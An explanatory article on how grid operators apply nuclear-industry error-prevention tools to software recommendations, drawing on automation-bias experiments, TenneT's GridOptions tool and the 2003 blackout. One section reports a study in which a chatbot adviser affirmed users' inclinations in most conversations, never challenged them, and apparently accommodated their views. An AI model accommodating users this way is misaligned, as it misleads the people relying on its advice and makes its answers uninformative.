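# Nuclear human performance tools and automated recommendations in utility control rooms

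## The error-prevention tools and the recommendations they now meet

Human performance tools are habits taught to workers and meant to prevent or catch errors as they work. One tool is reading a valve's label aloud before turning the valve, and another is having a colleague alongside confirm that it is the right valve. American nuclear plants turned these habits into a standard set, and electric utilities later adopted them for their own staff, including grid operators. Six matter here: questioning attitude, self-check, peer check, independent verification, stop when unsure and three-part communication.

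All six tools came into use to deal with human error. Control rooms are now getting software that recommends what to do next, and operators who have learned to challenge a colleague may not challenge the software in the same way.

### The operator's job

A system operator monitors and directs the transmission grid in real time from a control room. The grid is the high-voltage network that carries power from generators toward towns and large factories. Operators watch how heavily each line is loaded, keep voltages within limits and decide when a line can go out of service for repair. Much of the job is talking to people at other sites, such as telephoning a power station to change its output or telling someone at a substation to open a breaker, a switch that can interrupt a live circuit.

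Every line has a limit on how much power it can carry. Power flows over all available paths, so when a line fails, its share moves to neighbouring lines at once. If that pushes a neighbour past its limit, it may disconnect too, and a chain of such failures can end in a blackout. Operators therefore plan around contingencies, which are possible losses of a line, generator or other component that the grid must be able to survive. Engineers write N-0 for the grid with everything in service and N-1 for the grid with any one component missing. An operator may have to deal with an overload that has not happened, for example when a line at 70 percent of its limit would go to 115 percent if the line next to it failed.

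Operators can relieve an overloaded line in two main ways. They can redispatch, lowering generation on one side of the line and raising it on the other, which usually costs money because the generators have to be paid. They can also change the topology, the pattern in which breakers join lines together at substations, so that power takes a different route. Switching costs almost nothing, but the number of possible combinations grows very quickly as substations are added, and in practice operators rely on the few arrangements they know well. The software is meant to help them find others.

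### A recommendation on the screen

An automated recommendation is an action proposed by software that a person must accept before it takes effect. GridOptions, a program used by the Dutch grid company TenneT, makes such recommendations. Cheap land has attracted solar parks to one part of TenneT's 110-kilovolt network, and the lines there now run closer to their limits and in unfamiliar patterns. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, explains how the program looks for ways to relieve them. Most of the team work for TenneT or the software firm Artelys, so the paper is the makers' own account.

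The program starts from a forecast of the next day's generation and demand. For nine substations, it uses a fast approximation to calculate the line loadings under every permitted breaker arrangement, for each time step of the day, both at N-0 and with each component missing in turn. It discards arrangements that overload something and favours those that stay usable for many hours. It then combines arrangements into day-long plans, which the designers call strategies, using many different weightings of line loading against the amount of switching. It keeps twenty to thirty strategies, which the simulator that TenneT's operators already use recalculates in full. The first version is labelled AI, but it is a large search that does not learn from data, and the designers list machine learning only as a way to make it faster.

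The operator sees a table that lists, for each strategy and time step, the highest line loading at N-1 and at N-0, the number of substations to switch, and the number of busbar couplers (breakers that join two halves of a substation) left open. Yellow and red cells mark loadings past a warning threshold. Operators prefer the default strategy, which keeps every coupler closed, when it works. On one example day, it left lines overloaded at N-1 for many hours, while switching two substations in the morning eliminated nearly all of those overloads. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent.

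The first deployment was more limited than the full design. Operators have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before using it, and a new batch every evening would have overwhelmed them and taken too long to compute. So TenneT gave them a fixed shortlist, to be revised perhaps once a month after discussion with them, and the program only recalculates the loadings for each new day.

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) studied how TenneT's eight senior operators, the tool's only users, worked with it, and recorded three of them in detail. Each of the three first chose which data to load, then looked at the default strategy, found the congested hours and checked which lines were overloaded and by how much. The operator then brought up the alternatives, picked one, inspected its loadings and opened a drawing of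 the substation to see which switches would move. The operators made every decision and carried out every action. Some skipped the substation drawing because they already knew the switching, which is sensible for a short, fixed list but is also how operators can gradually stop checking.

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, including Jan Viebahn of TenneT, call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room. They argue that its menu of options, with evidence for and against each, guards against both too much reliance and too little, which a single proposal to accept or reject would not. The operator study did not test this plausible argument because, as the researchers acknowledge, no session included a poor proposal. The scores for operators' trust (69 out of 100,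 which the researchers call moderate) and perceived workload (zero, measured with the three recorded operators) do not show what an operator does when the tool is wrong.

A menu is also limited by the data behind it. In the recorded sessions, the choice of data source at the start determined everything the operator saw afterwards. The congestion and all the proposed fixes come from the same data, so an error in it would affect every option on the menu equally. The designers describe day-ahead data as usually flawed and want later versions to check strategies against a snapshot of the real grid.

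GridOptions works hours ahead and leaves operators plenty of room for judgment. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a Delft master's thesis from October 2025, still placed the first such tools in the same assisting role. A recommendation that arrives during an overload, with a single answer and a button to accept it, would test the operator's habits more severely.

### The tools and the steps of their use

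*Materials and Fuels Complex Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture Pocket Guide* (Crone, 2021) describes the error-prevention tools for staff at an Idaho National Laboratory site that handles nuclear fuels and experiments. It is written for people who work directly with equipment, and it explains why, when and how to use most of the tools.

Questioning attitude is the habit of looking for facts that would show an assumption or plan to be wrong before acting on it. Crone treats it as the basis of virtually all the other tools and gives it no numbered steps. Staff should challenge assumptions, look into anomalies and consider what could go badly. When something feels wrong, they pause and choose a suitable tool before going on, and when a co-worker questions them, they help that person settle the doubt. The habit is easy to teach, but because it often depends on a gut feeling, it is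 rather hard to rely on when checking automated recommendations. A tidy table with no red cells is unlikely to make anyone feel that something is wrong.

Self-check means pausing to confirm the right action on the right equipment and its expected result. Trainers teach it as Stop, Think, Act, Review:

1. Stop. Pause before the action and get rid of distractions.
2. Think. Confirm that the action suits the present state of the equipment, predict what the instruments should show afterwards, and decide what to do if they show something else.
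3. Act. Keep eyes on the component, touch it, compare its label with the written instruction, say its name aloud, and perform the action without letting go.
4. Review. Look for the predicted result, and carry out the fallback if it does not appear.

Crone recommends the sequence before critical tasks and any handling of equipment, after an interruption, under time pressure, on unfamiliar work and whenever something feels off. It mainly catches slips, such as when a worker means to open one breaker and opens the one beside it. Touching and naming the object keeps the worker's attention on it.

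In a peer check, a second person reviews an intended action before the first person takes it, and agrees or objects. Crone describes two people self-checking in parallel. They agree on the correct action and component, and the peer watches before and during the work and tells the performer whether the action matches the intention. Peer checking helps because someone who is not caught up in the task may see a hazard that the performer, intent on finishing, has stopped seeing. Peers who don't pay attention or don't maintain a questioning attitude defeat the purpose.

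Independent verification goes further, because a second person establishes the facts without relying on the first person's work. Crone separates the two people in time and distance so that neither influences the other. After the original act, a qualified verifier goes to the component, identifies it, confirms its position against the criteria and signs for it, without moving anything. If two people confirm an action separately but stand together while it happens, the guide classes that as concurrent verification. Checking afterwards suits a valve that will stay in one position for weeks. An operator about to open a breaker needs the facts beforehand, so in a control room the check has to come before the action, and the important part of the definition is that the second person establishes the facts independently.

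Stop when unsure is the rule that a worker in doubt halts, puts the work in a safe state and gets help. It is meant to counter the natural urge to press on. It applies when the work departs from the procedure or the briefing, conditions change, results differ from what the worker expected, or the worker does not know how to proceed. In Crone's guide, the worker suspends the activity, warns anyone at risk, reviews the situation, makes changes, tells co-workers and resumes. The worker notifies the shift supervisor where the site's rules require it, and issues a formal stop-work order if the problem remains unresolved.

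The last tool is three-part communication, in which the sender states a message, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms or corrects the repetition. Crone lists it as three-way communication and warns against assuming that a message has been received. It is meant to catch mishearing and misspeaking. If the sender says "breaker 12" and the receiver hears "breaker 20", the repetition reveals the mismatch. But if breaker 12 is the wrong breaker to open, both parties can complete the exchange perfectly and still open it.

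The same concern with people runs through the theory behind the tools. The first principle in Crone's guide is "People are fallible; even the best make mistakes." The guide sorts work by how much thought it demands and attaches an error rate to each kind:

| Kind of work | Usual cause of error | Error rate | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised actions needing little thought | Inattention | About 1 in 10,000 | 25% |
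| Following written or memorized rules | Misreading the situation | About 1 in 1,000 | 60% |
| Working out something new | A wrong mental picture | About 1 in 2 | 15% |

These are round figures for teaching and shouldn't be used in calculations, but the rates are for a person doing the work. The guide also has a table of conditions that make errors likely, which includes equipment problems such as confusing displays, hidden system responses and the lack of an alternative indication. In each case the equipment misleads a person, who then makes the error.

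Crone expects employees to understand that complex technology can fail in unpredictable ways. The Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009), on which much of this training is based, has a heading for equipment dependencies in the first volume's chapter on reducing error. But the tools have no step for when the equipment itself has proposed the action.

### From submarines and reactors to the grid

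The naval influence on the tools is easier to trace through people than through documents. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards across their plants. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus. The later texts derive from INPO's training material, which includes a human performance course reference from 2002 and a manual from 2006.

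The Department of Energy, which owns the US nuclear weapons sites and many national laboratories, patterned its courses on INPO's, with INPO's help. It published its handbook in two volumes in June 2009. In the preface to the first volume, it credits the commercial nuclear industry for the approach. It also names power grid dispatch centers, along with aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, among the organizations that work under trying conditions and have very few accidents.

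In the Department of Energy's *June 2022 Technical Standards Newsletter* (2022), Rizwan Shah, an adviser on organizational culture at the department, wrote that the two volumes had become core references for power distribution grid utilities, among many others. He also listed INPO, where the material originated. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability rules for the continent's grid, requires three-part communication for spoken operating instructions.

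NERC expected a successor to the 2009 handbook in 2025, but it seems not to have been published. Shah's article announced a rewrite that would change about a quarter of the first volume and half of the second. EFCOG (2025), an association of Department of Energy site contractors, recorded in January 2025 that a technical writer had merged the revisions into one document and that comments were due by February 1. The revision was still on EFCOG's task list in April, and the 2009 edition was still in force a year later. DNFSB (2026), the federal safety board for defense nuclear facilities, gave June 2009 as the latest issue date in its February list of standards, and the Department of Energy's catalog entry of April 24, 2026 marks *DOE-HDBK-1028-2009, Human Performance Improvement Handbook, Volume 1 and 2* as "Current".

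The delay may matter less than it seems for automated advice. Shah said the rewrite was prompted by advances in neuroscience and a newer school of safety thinking, which studies how work succeeds under changing conditions as well as how it fails. Shah did not mention software that recommends actions. The draft may still cover it, but for now a control room that wants to apply the tools to an automated adviser has to work out how to do so itself.

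### A recommendation with a wrong breaker in it

A simple invented example shows what such an application must handle. Line 1 can carry 400 megawatts (MW), and its meter reads 432 MW. A tool on the operator's screen proposes two moves. The first shifts 80 MW of generation from a plant on the sending side of the line to a plant on the receiving side. About half of that power had been flowing over Line 1, so the shift takes 40 MW off it. The second opens breaker 12.

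Breaker 12 feeds power from Line 1 to Dale, a town substation that draws 60 MW. Dale has a second supply, which comes from elsewhere through breaker 7. In the tool's calculation, each supply carries half the load, so opening breaker 12 moves 30 MW off Line 1 and onto the other supply. The forecast for Line 1 after both moves is 432 − 40 − 30 = 362 MW, well inside the limit.

But breaker 7 is open, because a maintenance crew opened it that morning. The signal that reports its position had failed the week before, and the database still has the "closed" that somebody typed in by hand. All 60 MW for Dale is therefore coming through breaker 12, and opening that breaker would black out the town.

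The meter on Line 1 would then read 432 − 40 − 60 = 332 MW, which is better than the forecast. An operator who checked only Line 1 during the Review step would think the plan had gone well.

The switching log and a meter in the control room contradict the tool. The log has an entry for the crew's work that morning, and the meter on the supply behind breaker 7 reads zero where the tool's calculation has 30 MW. An operator who checked either before acting would be challenging the recommendation, which means testing it against evidence the tool did not supply or asking what it is based on. An operator who instead accepts the recommendation because it came from the tool shows automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence. Psychologists have studied this tendency in many experiments. Opening breaker 12 would then be a commission error, following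 a wrong automated recommendation that other available information contradicts.

The same bad entry can cause trouble even when the tool makes no recommendation. Dale has had only one supply since the morning, and the town would lose power if that supply failed. The tool's contingency check counts two supplies and raises no warning. If the operator misses the risk to Dale because the tool gave no warning, that is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the machine did not report it.

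## Whether people challenge a machine as they would a colleague

Suppose a colleague at the next desk had proposed opening breaker 12. The operator could ask how much of Dale's load the other supply was carrying, and where that figure came from. The colleague might answer from the database, then hesitate, remember the crew that went out that morning and offer to ring the substation. The operator would also know from experience how careful the colleague was about switching, and both would have to explain the decision if Dale lost power.

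A colleague has a track record, shows doubt and shares responsibility, all of which give a challenger something to probe. A machine may offer a weak version of each, or nothing. Joe, O'Hara and colleagues made this comparison for nuclear control rooms in *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* (2014). They drew seven principles of good teamwork from research on crews, looked for each one in automation, and found that the principles translate poorly. People talk freely and time their interruptions to suit a busy teammate, while a machine exchanges only the kinds of information its programmers provided for. Designers can give automation the authority to act, but the people in the room stay responsible for the result. Automation also has no equivalent of the give and take that crew members use to settle a disagreement.

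Some of that list is out of date, since language models now answer questions in ordinary sentences, but the point about responsibility still holds. Joe and colleagues also cite a finding that people relate to automation much as they relate to human teammates, which makes the differences matter more. An operator may therefore trust a machine as if it were a colleague who would speak up if something looked odd.

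*Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a paper on AI advice about health questions, reviews earlier research on how people judge advisers. An adviser's reputation grows slowly over many good answers and collapses after a couple of bad ones. But people have trouble ignoring an adviser they no longer trust. In experiments with numerical estimates, persistently bad advice shifted people's final answers by almost 50 percent when they thought the advice perfect, about 30 percent when they thought it average, and about 10 percent even when they thought it bad.

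In a control room, a tool's track record can mislead operators. The tool in the Dale example could have been right for months, because its error came from data that were good until a signal failed. A careless colleague tends to be careless on many jobs, but a bad database entry does no visible harm until the tool proposes something that depends on it.

Doubt is probably the easiest of the four for designers to supply, but they often leave it out. GridOptions colours its cells by line loading, so an operator can't tell from the colours how far to trust the underlying forecast.

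### The same advice under two labels

Experiments do not consistently support NERC's claim, in a 2024 white paper on artificial intelligence in grid operations, that people more readily assume a machine is right than a human. Researchers have many times given people identical advice, told some that it came from a machine and others that it came from a person, and compared how often each group followed it.

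The best support comes from eight experiments by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, which a workshop report, *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), summarizes. Members of the public made estimates and forecasts, for instance about a picture or romantic attraction. They were more receptive to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The researchers called this algorithm appreciation. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which is closer to an operator's position.

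*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues that found the opposite. People who saw an algorithm make a mistake gave its advice less weight afterwards, even when the algorithm outperformed humans.

The kind of task seems to explain part of the conflict. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), participants gave an answer, saw advice under an AI label or a human label, and could then revise. The researchers recorded whether each participant changed the answer at all and, for those who did, how far they went. They measured the distance as the weight of advice:

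weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first says 40, sees advice of 80 and settles on 60 has given the advice a weight of 0.5, because they moved 20 of the 40 points toward it. On three tasks, involving art, cities and census data, participants changed their answers about six percentage points more often under the AI label. On a task about sarcasm, they changed them about six points less often (34 percent of the time against 40). The label mainly affected whether people changed their answers, and made little difference to how far they moved when they did. A plausible explanation is that people consider whether machines are good at the kind of task involved, and most operators would say that machines are clearly good at power-flow calculations.

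The experimenters' wording may explain more of it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes research in which the way an experiment framed the human and the algorithm changed how competent each appeared, enough to produce aversion to the algorithm in some studies and appreciation of it in others. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), readers rated the same AI-written text a little under half a standard deviation higher when it was labeled as an expert's than when it had no label. According to *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), writing style and labels have separate effects that roughly add up. Style mostly changed how readers judged the message, and the label changed how much expertise they assumed behind it.

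Experiments with professionals doing their own kind of work are more useful for control rooms. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who have less training in reading chest X-rays. Each participant reviewed eight X-rays with a suggested diagnosis attached. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but some participants saw them attributed to an AI system and others to an experienced radiologist. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong.

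The radiologists rated the advice as worse when it carried the AI label, but they did not follow it less. Wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy among both the radiologists and the other physicians, and the label made no significant difference. About 28 percent of the radiologists and about 42 percent of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis on both cases with wrong advice. Another 28 percent of the radiologists rejected the wrong advice both times.

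I would not be surprised if the same held for system operators, who are also professionals who regularly receive mostly good advice.

The radiologists' comments about the machine did not predict how they used its advice, and the trust scores from TenneT's operators may not predict their behavior either.

The experiment ran on a website, with no patient at risk. Participants could not question the radiologist supposedly behind the text, although being able to ask questions is what makes a colleague easiest to challenge. The label experiments generally share this weakness, because they compare attitudes toward two kinds of source and leave out what happens when a challenger gets an answer.

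A later experiment with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used only correct advice. This time the label hardly affected the ratings, and physicians were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. One explanation the researchers offer is that physicians in the first experiment had also seen wrong advice, and people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a human's.

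Air traffic controllers sometimes reject a machine's advice even when it repeats their own earlier solution. For *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) had 16 professional controllers resolve simulated conflicts between aircraft with the help of software advisories, some of which were replays of the controller's own solutions. The controllers rejected 61 of 256 replays, or 24 percent. They may have disliked taking advice from a machine, but the researchers also suggest that controllers may solve the same problem differently on different days, or resist advisories from anyone, including colleagues. A rejection alone is also not a challenge, because a controller who rejects a sound solution without examining it has checked no more than one who accepts a bad solution without examining it.

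People may give up firm beliefs more readily than one would hope when an AI recommendation contradicts those beliefs. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21, before and after an AI recommendation of "more likely over" or "more likely under". Across 60,252 pairs of answers, people changed their estimates most when the recommendation contradicted a belief they were almost certain of. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, and a guess about a stranger's age is easier to give up than a meter reading. But the same pattern would be a problem in a control room, where an operator who is sure that breaker 7 is open most needs to resist a recommendation that assumes it is closed.

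### A computer against the gauges

A recommendation can also conflict with an operator's instruments. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes three experiments on that conflict. In her group's simulated flights, students had often followed a computer's wrong prompt over gauges they knew to be accurate. To find out whether they had never looked at the gauges or had looked and given the computer more weight, she presented both sources to students in writing and asked them to choose.

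In the nuclear version, 61 students imagined themselves as shift supervisors. For half of them, the computer reported an overheating core and recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges showed nothing wrong. For the other half, the gauges pointed to overheating and the computer, after a manual request to check again, reported that all systems were fine. Each student then made a series of choices in which the computer and the gauges were each described as either 80 or 90 percent reliable, and failing to shut down an overheating reactor either did or did not endanger the public. The report gives 18 choices per student, but three factors with two levels each make only eight combinations. That number fits the airplane and car versions, which had three levels of reliability for each source.

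Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The mean was 0.04. It was 0.01 in the airplane version (70 students) and −0.01 in the car version (69 students). With both sources in plain view, the students had no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that commission errors happen mainly because people act before consulting the other information.

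However, the average hides a strong tendency to side with whichever source called for action. When the computer called for a shutdown, the mean was +0.36, and when the gauges did, it was −0.38. If a share p of choices follows the computer, the mean is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. So 68 percent of choices followed the computer in the first case, and 69 percent followed the gauges in the second. The tendency was stronger when doing nothing might release radioactivity. In the car version, it disappeared when acting meant stopping late at night in a dangerous neighbourhood. In the airplane version, both sources called for action, each for shutting down a different engine, and the students mostly followed the more reliable one.

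Individual students also differed a good deal. In the airplane version they fell into two clusters, one that followed about two-thirds of the computer's choices and one that followed about one-third. A crew with no bias on average could easily include both kinds of people.

In the Dale example, the tool proposes opening a breaker, while the zero on the meter behind breaker 7 is a reason to do nothing. If operators lean toward action as the students did, the tool's proposal has an advantage, but a colleague who urged the same switching would have the same advantage.

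The experiments can't settle NERC's statement because they tested a computer against gauges, which are also machines, rather than against a colleague. The participants were students reading a scenario, and the experimenter told them exactly how reliable each source was, which an operator seldom knows about a tool or a colleague.

### An adviser that answers back

An operator can ask a conversational adviser for its reasons and object to them, which restores part of the exchange that the label experiments removed. NREL, the US renewable energy laboratory, has a generative model for the electric grid called eGridGPT.

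Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compared live conversations with AI and human advisers. Participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, one group discussed the choice by text with ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a fellow participant, and a third had no discussion. The experimenters truthfully told participants which kind of adviser they would get, but about a third of those with a human adviser did not believe the adviser was human.

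Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, each by nine-tenths of a standard deviation or more. It wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for a human adviser, and explained its recommendations far more often. It also affirmed what the participant was inclined to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the humans. Human advisers openly challenged the participant in 3 percent of conversations, and the chatbot never did. Yet average donations were £26 after talking to the chatbot, £28 after talking to a person and £30 after talking to nobody, and the differences were not statistically significant. As with the radiologists, who rated the machine lower but followed it just as much, participants' ratings did not match how much they followed the advice.

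In a side test, the researchers asked the model directly how to split the prize, and it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 tries. In conversation, when it suggested an amount at all, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. The human advisers resembled the people they advised because both came from the same population. Maier and colleagues think the model came to resemble those people by accommodating their views.

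A control-room adviser may be less likely to back down when challenged, because an overloaded line has a correct answer and a donation does not. But a challenge is useful only if the response depends on whether the recommendation is right. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a colleague who is asked "are you sure?" backs down on 80 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones. Either response then tells the operator a lot. The colleague backs down 170 times (80 + 90), and in 80 of those cases, or 47 percent, the recommendation was wrong. The colleague stands firm the other 830 times, and only 20 of those recommendations, about 2 percent, were wrong.

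Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and backs down 90 percent of the time when challenged, whether or not it was right. It retreats on 90 wrong recommendations and 810 right ones, so 10 percent of the retreats involve a wrong recommendation. That is the same as the error rate before the challenge, so the operator learns nothing from a retreat. A chatbot that always defends itself in fluent paragraphs is equally uninformative, since it defends all 1,000 recommendations, including the 100 wrong ones. It may do more harm, because an operator who has read a good explanation will feel that the checking is done.

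In the Dale example, an operator might ask a conversational adviser whether breaker 7 is closed. The adviser would find the hand-typed "closed" in the database and answer yes, perhaps with a clear account of how the two supplies share the load. Its reasoning could be correct even though the entry is wrong. If the operator insisted that breaker 7 was open, the adviser might apologize and withdraw the plan, but it might do the same for an operator who was mistaken. The operator would learn more by asking which readings the plan depends on and checking one of them against another source.

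People may also care less about an adviser's reasoning as they hand over more of the work. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants first read advice from several AI advisers, then chose advisers for new tasks in which the AI would be consulted, write a draft or act for them. When reading the advice, they preferred an adviser whose reasoning fitted their values to one whose decisions did. That preference weakened when they chose advisers for the new tasks, and they shifted toward advisers that recommended the decisions they favoured. Some of the shift may come from a new option to decline any adviser, which 27 percent took for one drafting task. If operators behave similarly, they will question a recommendation's reasoning least when they already like the recommendation.

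### The telephone calls of August 14, 2003

Operators in Ohio trusted a machine that showed nothing wrong for more than an hour, even as several colleagues told them otherwise by telephone. The blackout that followed spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs the afternoon from logs, interviews and telephone transcripts.

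The operators worked for FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. Its alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, when the last valid alarm came in. Nobody had set up a warning for a failure of the alarm software, so none appeared on the operators' screens. The rest of the control system generally went on collecting correct readings, but operators depend on alarms to direct them to the readings that matter. Two servers then failed, at 14:41 and 14:54. The computer staff were paged automatically and restarted the main server by 15:08. The alarms still did not work, but the staff did not check this with the operators.

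Three large transmission lines failed over the next hour after touching overgrown trees. In the table below, AEP is the neighbouring utility, MISO is the regional coordinator responsible for overseeing FirstEnergy's grid, and PJM is AEP's coordinator.

| Time | State of the grid | Caller and message | Response at FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | Star–South Canton line tripped at 14:27 and reclosed | AEP asks about the trip | Operators have seen nothing at their end |
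| 15:19 | Harding–Chamberlin line out since 15:05 | AEP confirms the 14:27 trip from relay evidence | No alarms, so no problem |
| From 15:35 | Hanna–Juniper line also out since 15:32 | Two power plants and another FirstEnergy control center report disturbances | "somebody else's problem" |
| 15:36 | Unchanged | MISO warns of a possible overload | Operators do not recognize an emergency |
| 15:42 | Star–South Canton line out for good since 15:41 | Perry nuclear plant reports more voltage swings | One operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating |
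| 15:45 | Smaller lines begin to fail | AEP reports the Star–South Canton loss and further overloads | Operators recognize that the breakers at Star are open |
| 15:46 | Unchanged | Perry warns that its unit is close to tripping | Operators start sending staff to substations |
| 15:56 | Sammis–Star line overloaded | PJM reports the overload | "AEP must have lost some major stuff" |

The task force's report gives two times for AEP's first call, 14:32 in the main account and 14:35 in a side note. FirstEnergy stated that it discovered the Harding–Chamberlin outage because of MISO's call at 15:36, but the investigators found nothing in the logs or transcripts to show that it knew of the outage before the blackout.

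The operators could not have checked the first call by looking at the breakers, because the line had reclosed and the breakers would have shown their normal position. The useful evidence was that FirstEnergy's own event log had no entry for the trip AEP had recorded at 14:27, so one of the two records had to be wrong. At 14:51 the operators discussed the call, worried that they had seen no sign of the trip, and did not pursue it. They took the lack of an alarm as evidence that the caller was wrong, though it was equally good evidence that the alarms were not working.

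After 15:05 the operators could easily have checked callers' reports against actual breaker positions, because the Harding–Chamberlin line stayed out and its breakers stayed open. They did not do so until AEP told them, around 15:45, that a line had tripped and locked out. They had questioned the callers all along but had no habit of questioning the alarm system, an error that a questioning attitude ought to catch. The operator who rang the computer staff at 15:42 did notice that people were reporting trips the event summary didn't show, and he concluded that "we've got something seriously sick." Seventy minutes had passed since AEP's first call, and the investigators found no sign that he told the other operators at that moment.

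This case is weaker support for NERC's statement than it first appears. The callers worked at other sites and described their own equipment, so trouble on their side was a reasonable first guess. Some of what they said was also wrong or tentative. A tree-trimming crew reported a fault at 15:45 but named the wrong line, which the operator could see was still carrying power. At 15:20, AEP decided to treat its relay evidence as a "fluke". Inside FirstEnergy's control room, operators kept separate handwritten logs, one operator sat across the hall, and few of the clues reached more than one person. MISO should have been an independent check, but its analysis software was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04, partly because an analyst forgot to switch its automatic runs back on. Investigators also don't examine the occasions when operators rightly discount a strange telephone call.

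NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the causes to the decisions and omissions of people and organizations, and explicitly declines to list "the alarm processor failed" among them. That is fair to the extent that operators practiced in handling an alarm system that had gone silent could have recovered. If the operators had taken AEP's first call as a reason to doubt their screens, they would have had 33 minutes before the first of the three lines went out for good. By 15:46 the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron, and the task force thinks even this may have come too late. The Sammis–Star line failed at 16:06, and the cascade began.

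## Turning a questioning attitude into specific checks

General advice to be sceptical would probably not have led the FirstEnergy operators to doubt the alarm software instead of the callers. In two experiments that Skitka reported to NASA, students got similar advice about an unreliable computer aid, and most of it had surprisingly little effect.

### Simulated flights with an unreliable aid

In the first experiment, 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Keeping a moving target centred with a joystick took most of their attention. They also had to press one button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and another when the needle on one of four gauges entered its red zone. The eight flights included 100 such events in total.

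Half of the students also had an automated aid, which announced events in a corner of the screen and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always accurate, and checking the right gauge would have shown them what to do.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Only one of them followed none, and nearly half followed five or six.

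Yet the aided students did better overall. Skitka reports the total scores, the scores on the 88 events where the aid worked, and the error counts. The remaining figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
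| 6 events with a wrong recommendation | 2.08 | About 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid prevented about 11 errors on ordinary events and caused about 6 where it failed. That is a net benefit if all errors are equally harmful, as they were in the simulation. If the errors it caused were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as those it prevented (11.18 / 6.19), it would have done more harm than good. In a control room, a single bad recommendation can exceed that ratio, since opening breaker 12 would black out a town.

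The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, so a high opinion of it does not explain why they followed it. It was right 94 percent of the time, both in announcing events and in recommending responses, and they guessed about 82 percent for each. Still, students who thought the aid gave more wrong recommendations tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text states this relationship the other way round, but the figures point to this reading. Commission errors correlated more strongly (0.66) with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. The students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining to themselves what they had just done.

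### What happened when the experimenters told people to verify

The second experiment tested remedies with 144 students and half as many flights, and again included six unannounced events and six wrong recommendations. Forty-eight students flew alone and the other 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the screen and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

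Each crew received one of three kinds of training. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's recommendations against the map and gauges, and a second group that they must. They gave the third group the same instruction as the second, but also told them that people tend to rely too much on such aids and described omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews in each group, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every recommendation.

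Crews told that they could verify followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong recommendations. Crews told that they must verify followed 3.31, and those who learned about the errors followed 2.59. Only the last group did significantly better than the others. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member had a significant effect. A parallel study at NASA's Ames center found that the bias persisted in two-person pilot crews, but it included no solo pilots for comparison.

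With 32 crews in each training group and widely varying scores, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from the plain order to verify, but it does show that the order was far from enough. Teaching people about the errors cut commission errors by about a third, which makes it worth doing, but the taught crews still followed 43 percent of the wrong recommendations. They had also been told to verify, so it's unclear whether the teaching would have worked without that order.

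Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 of six. A likely reason is that a wrong recommendation gives the operator something to check, while a problem the aid misses does not. Operators who are told to watch for missing messages must still decide when to look, and they are usually busy. A control room can schedule the check instead, for example by having an operator compare the breaker positions around a heavily loaded line with the event log every hour, whether or not an alarm has sounded.

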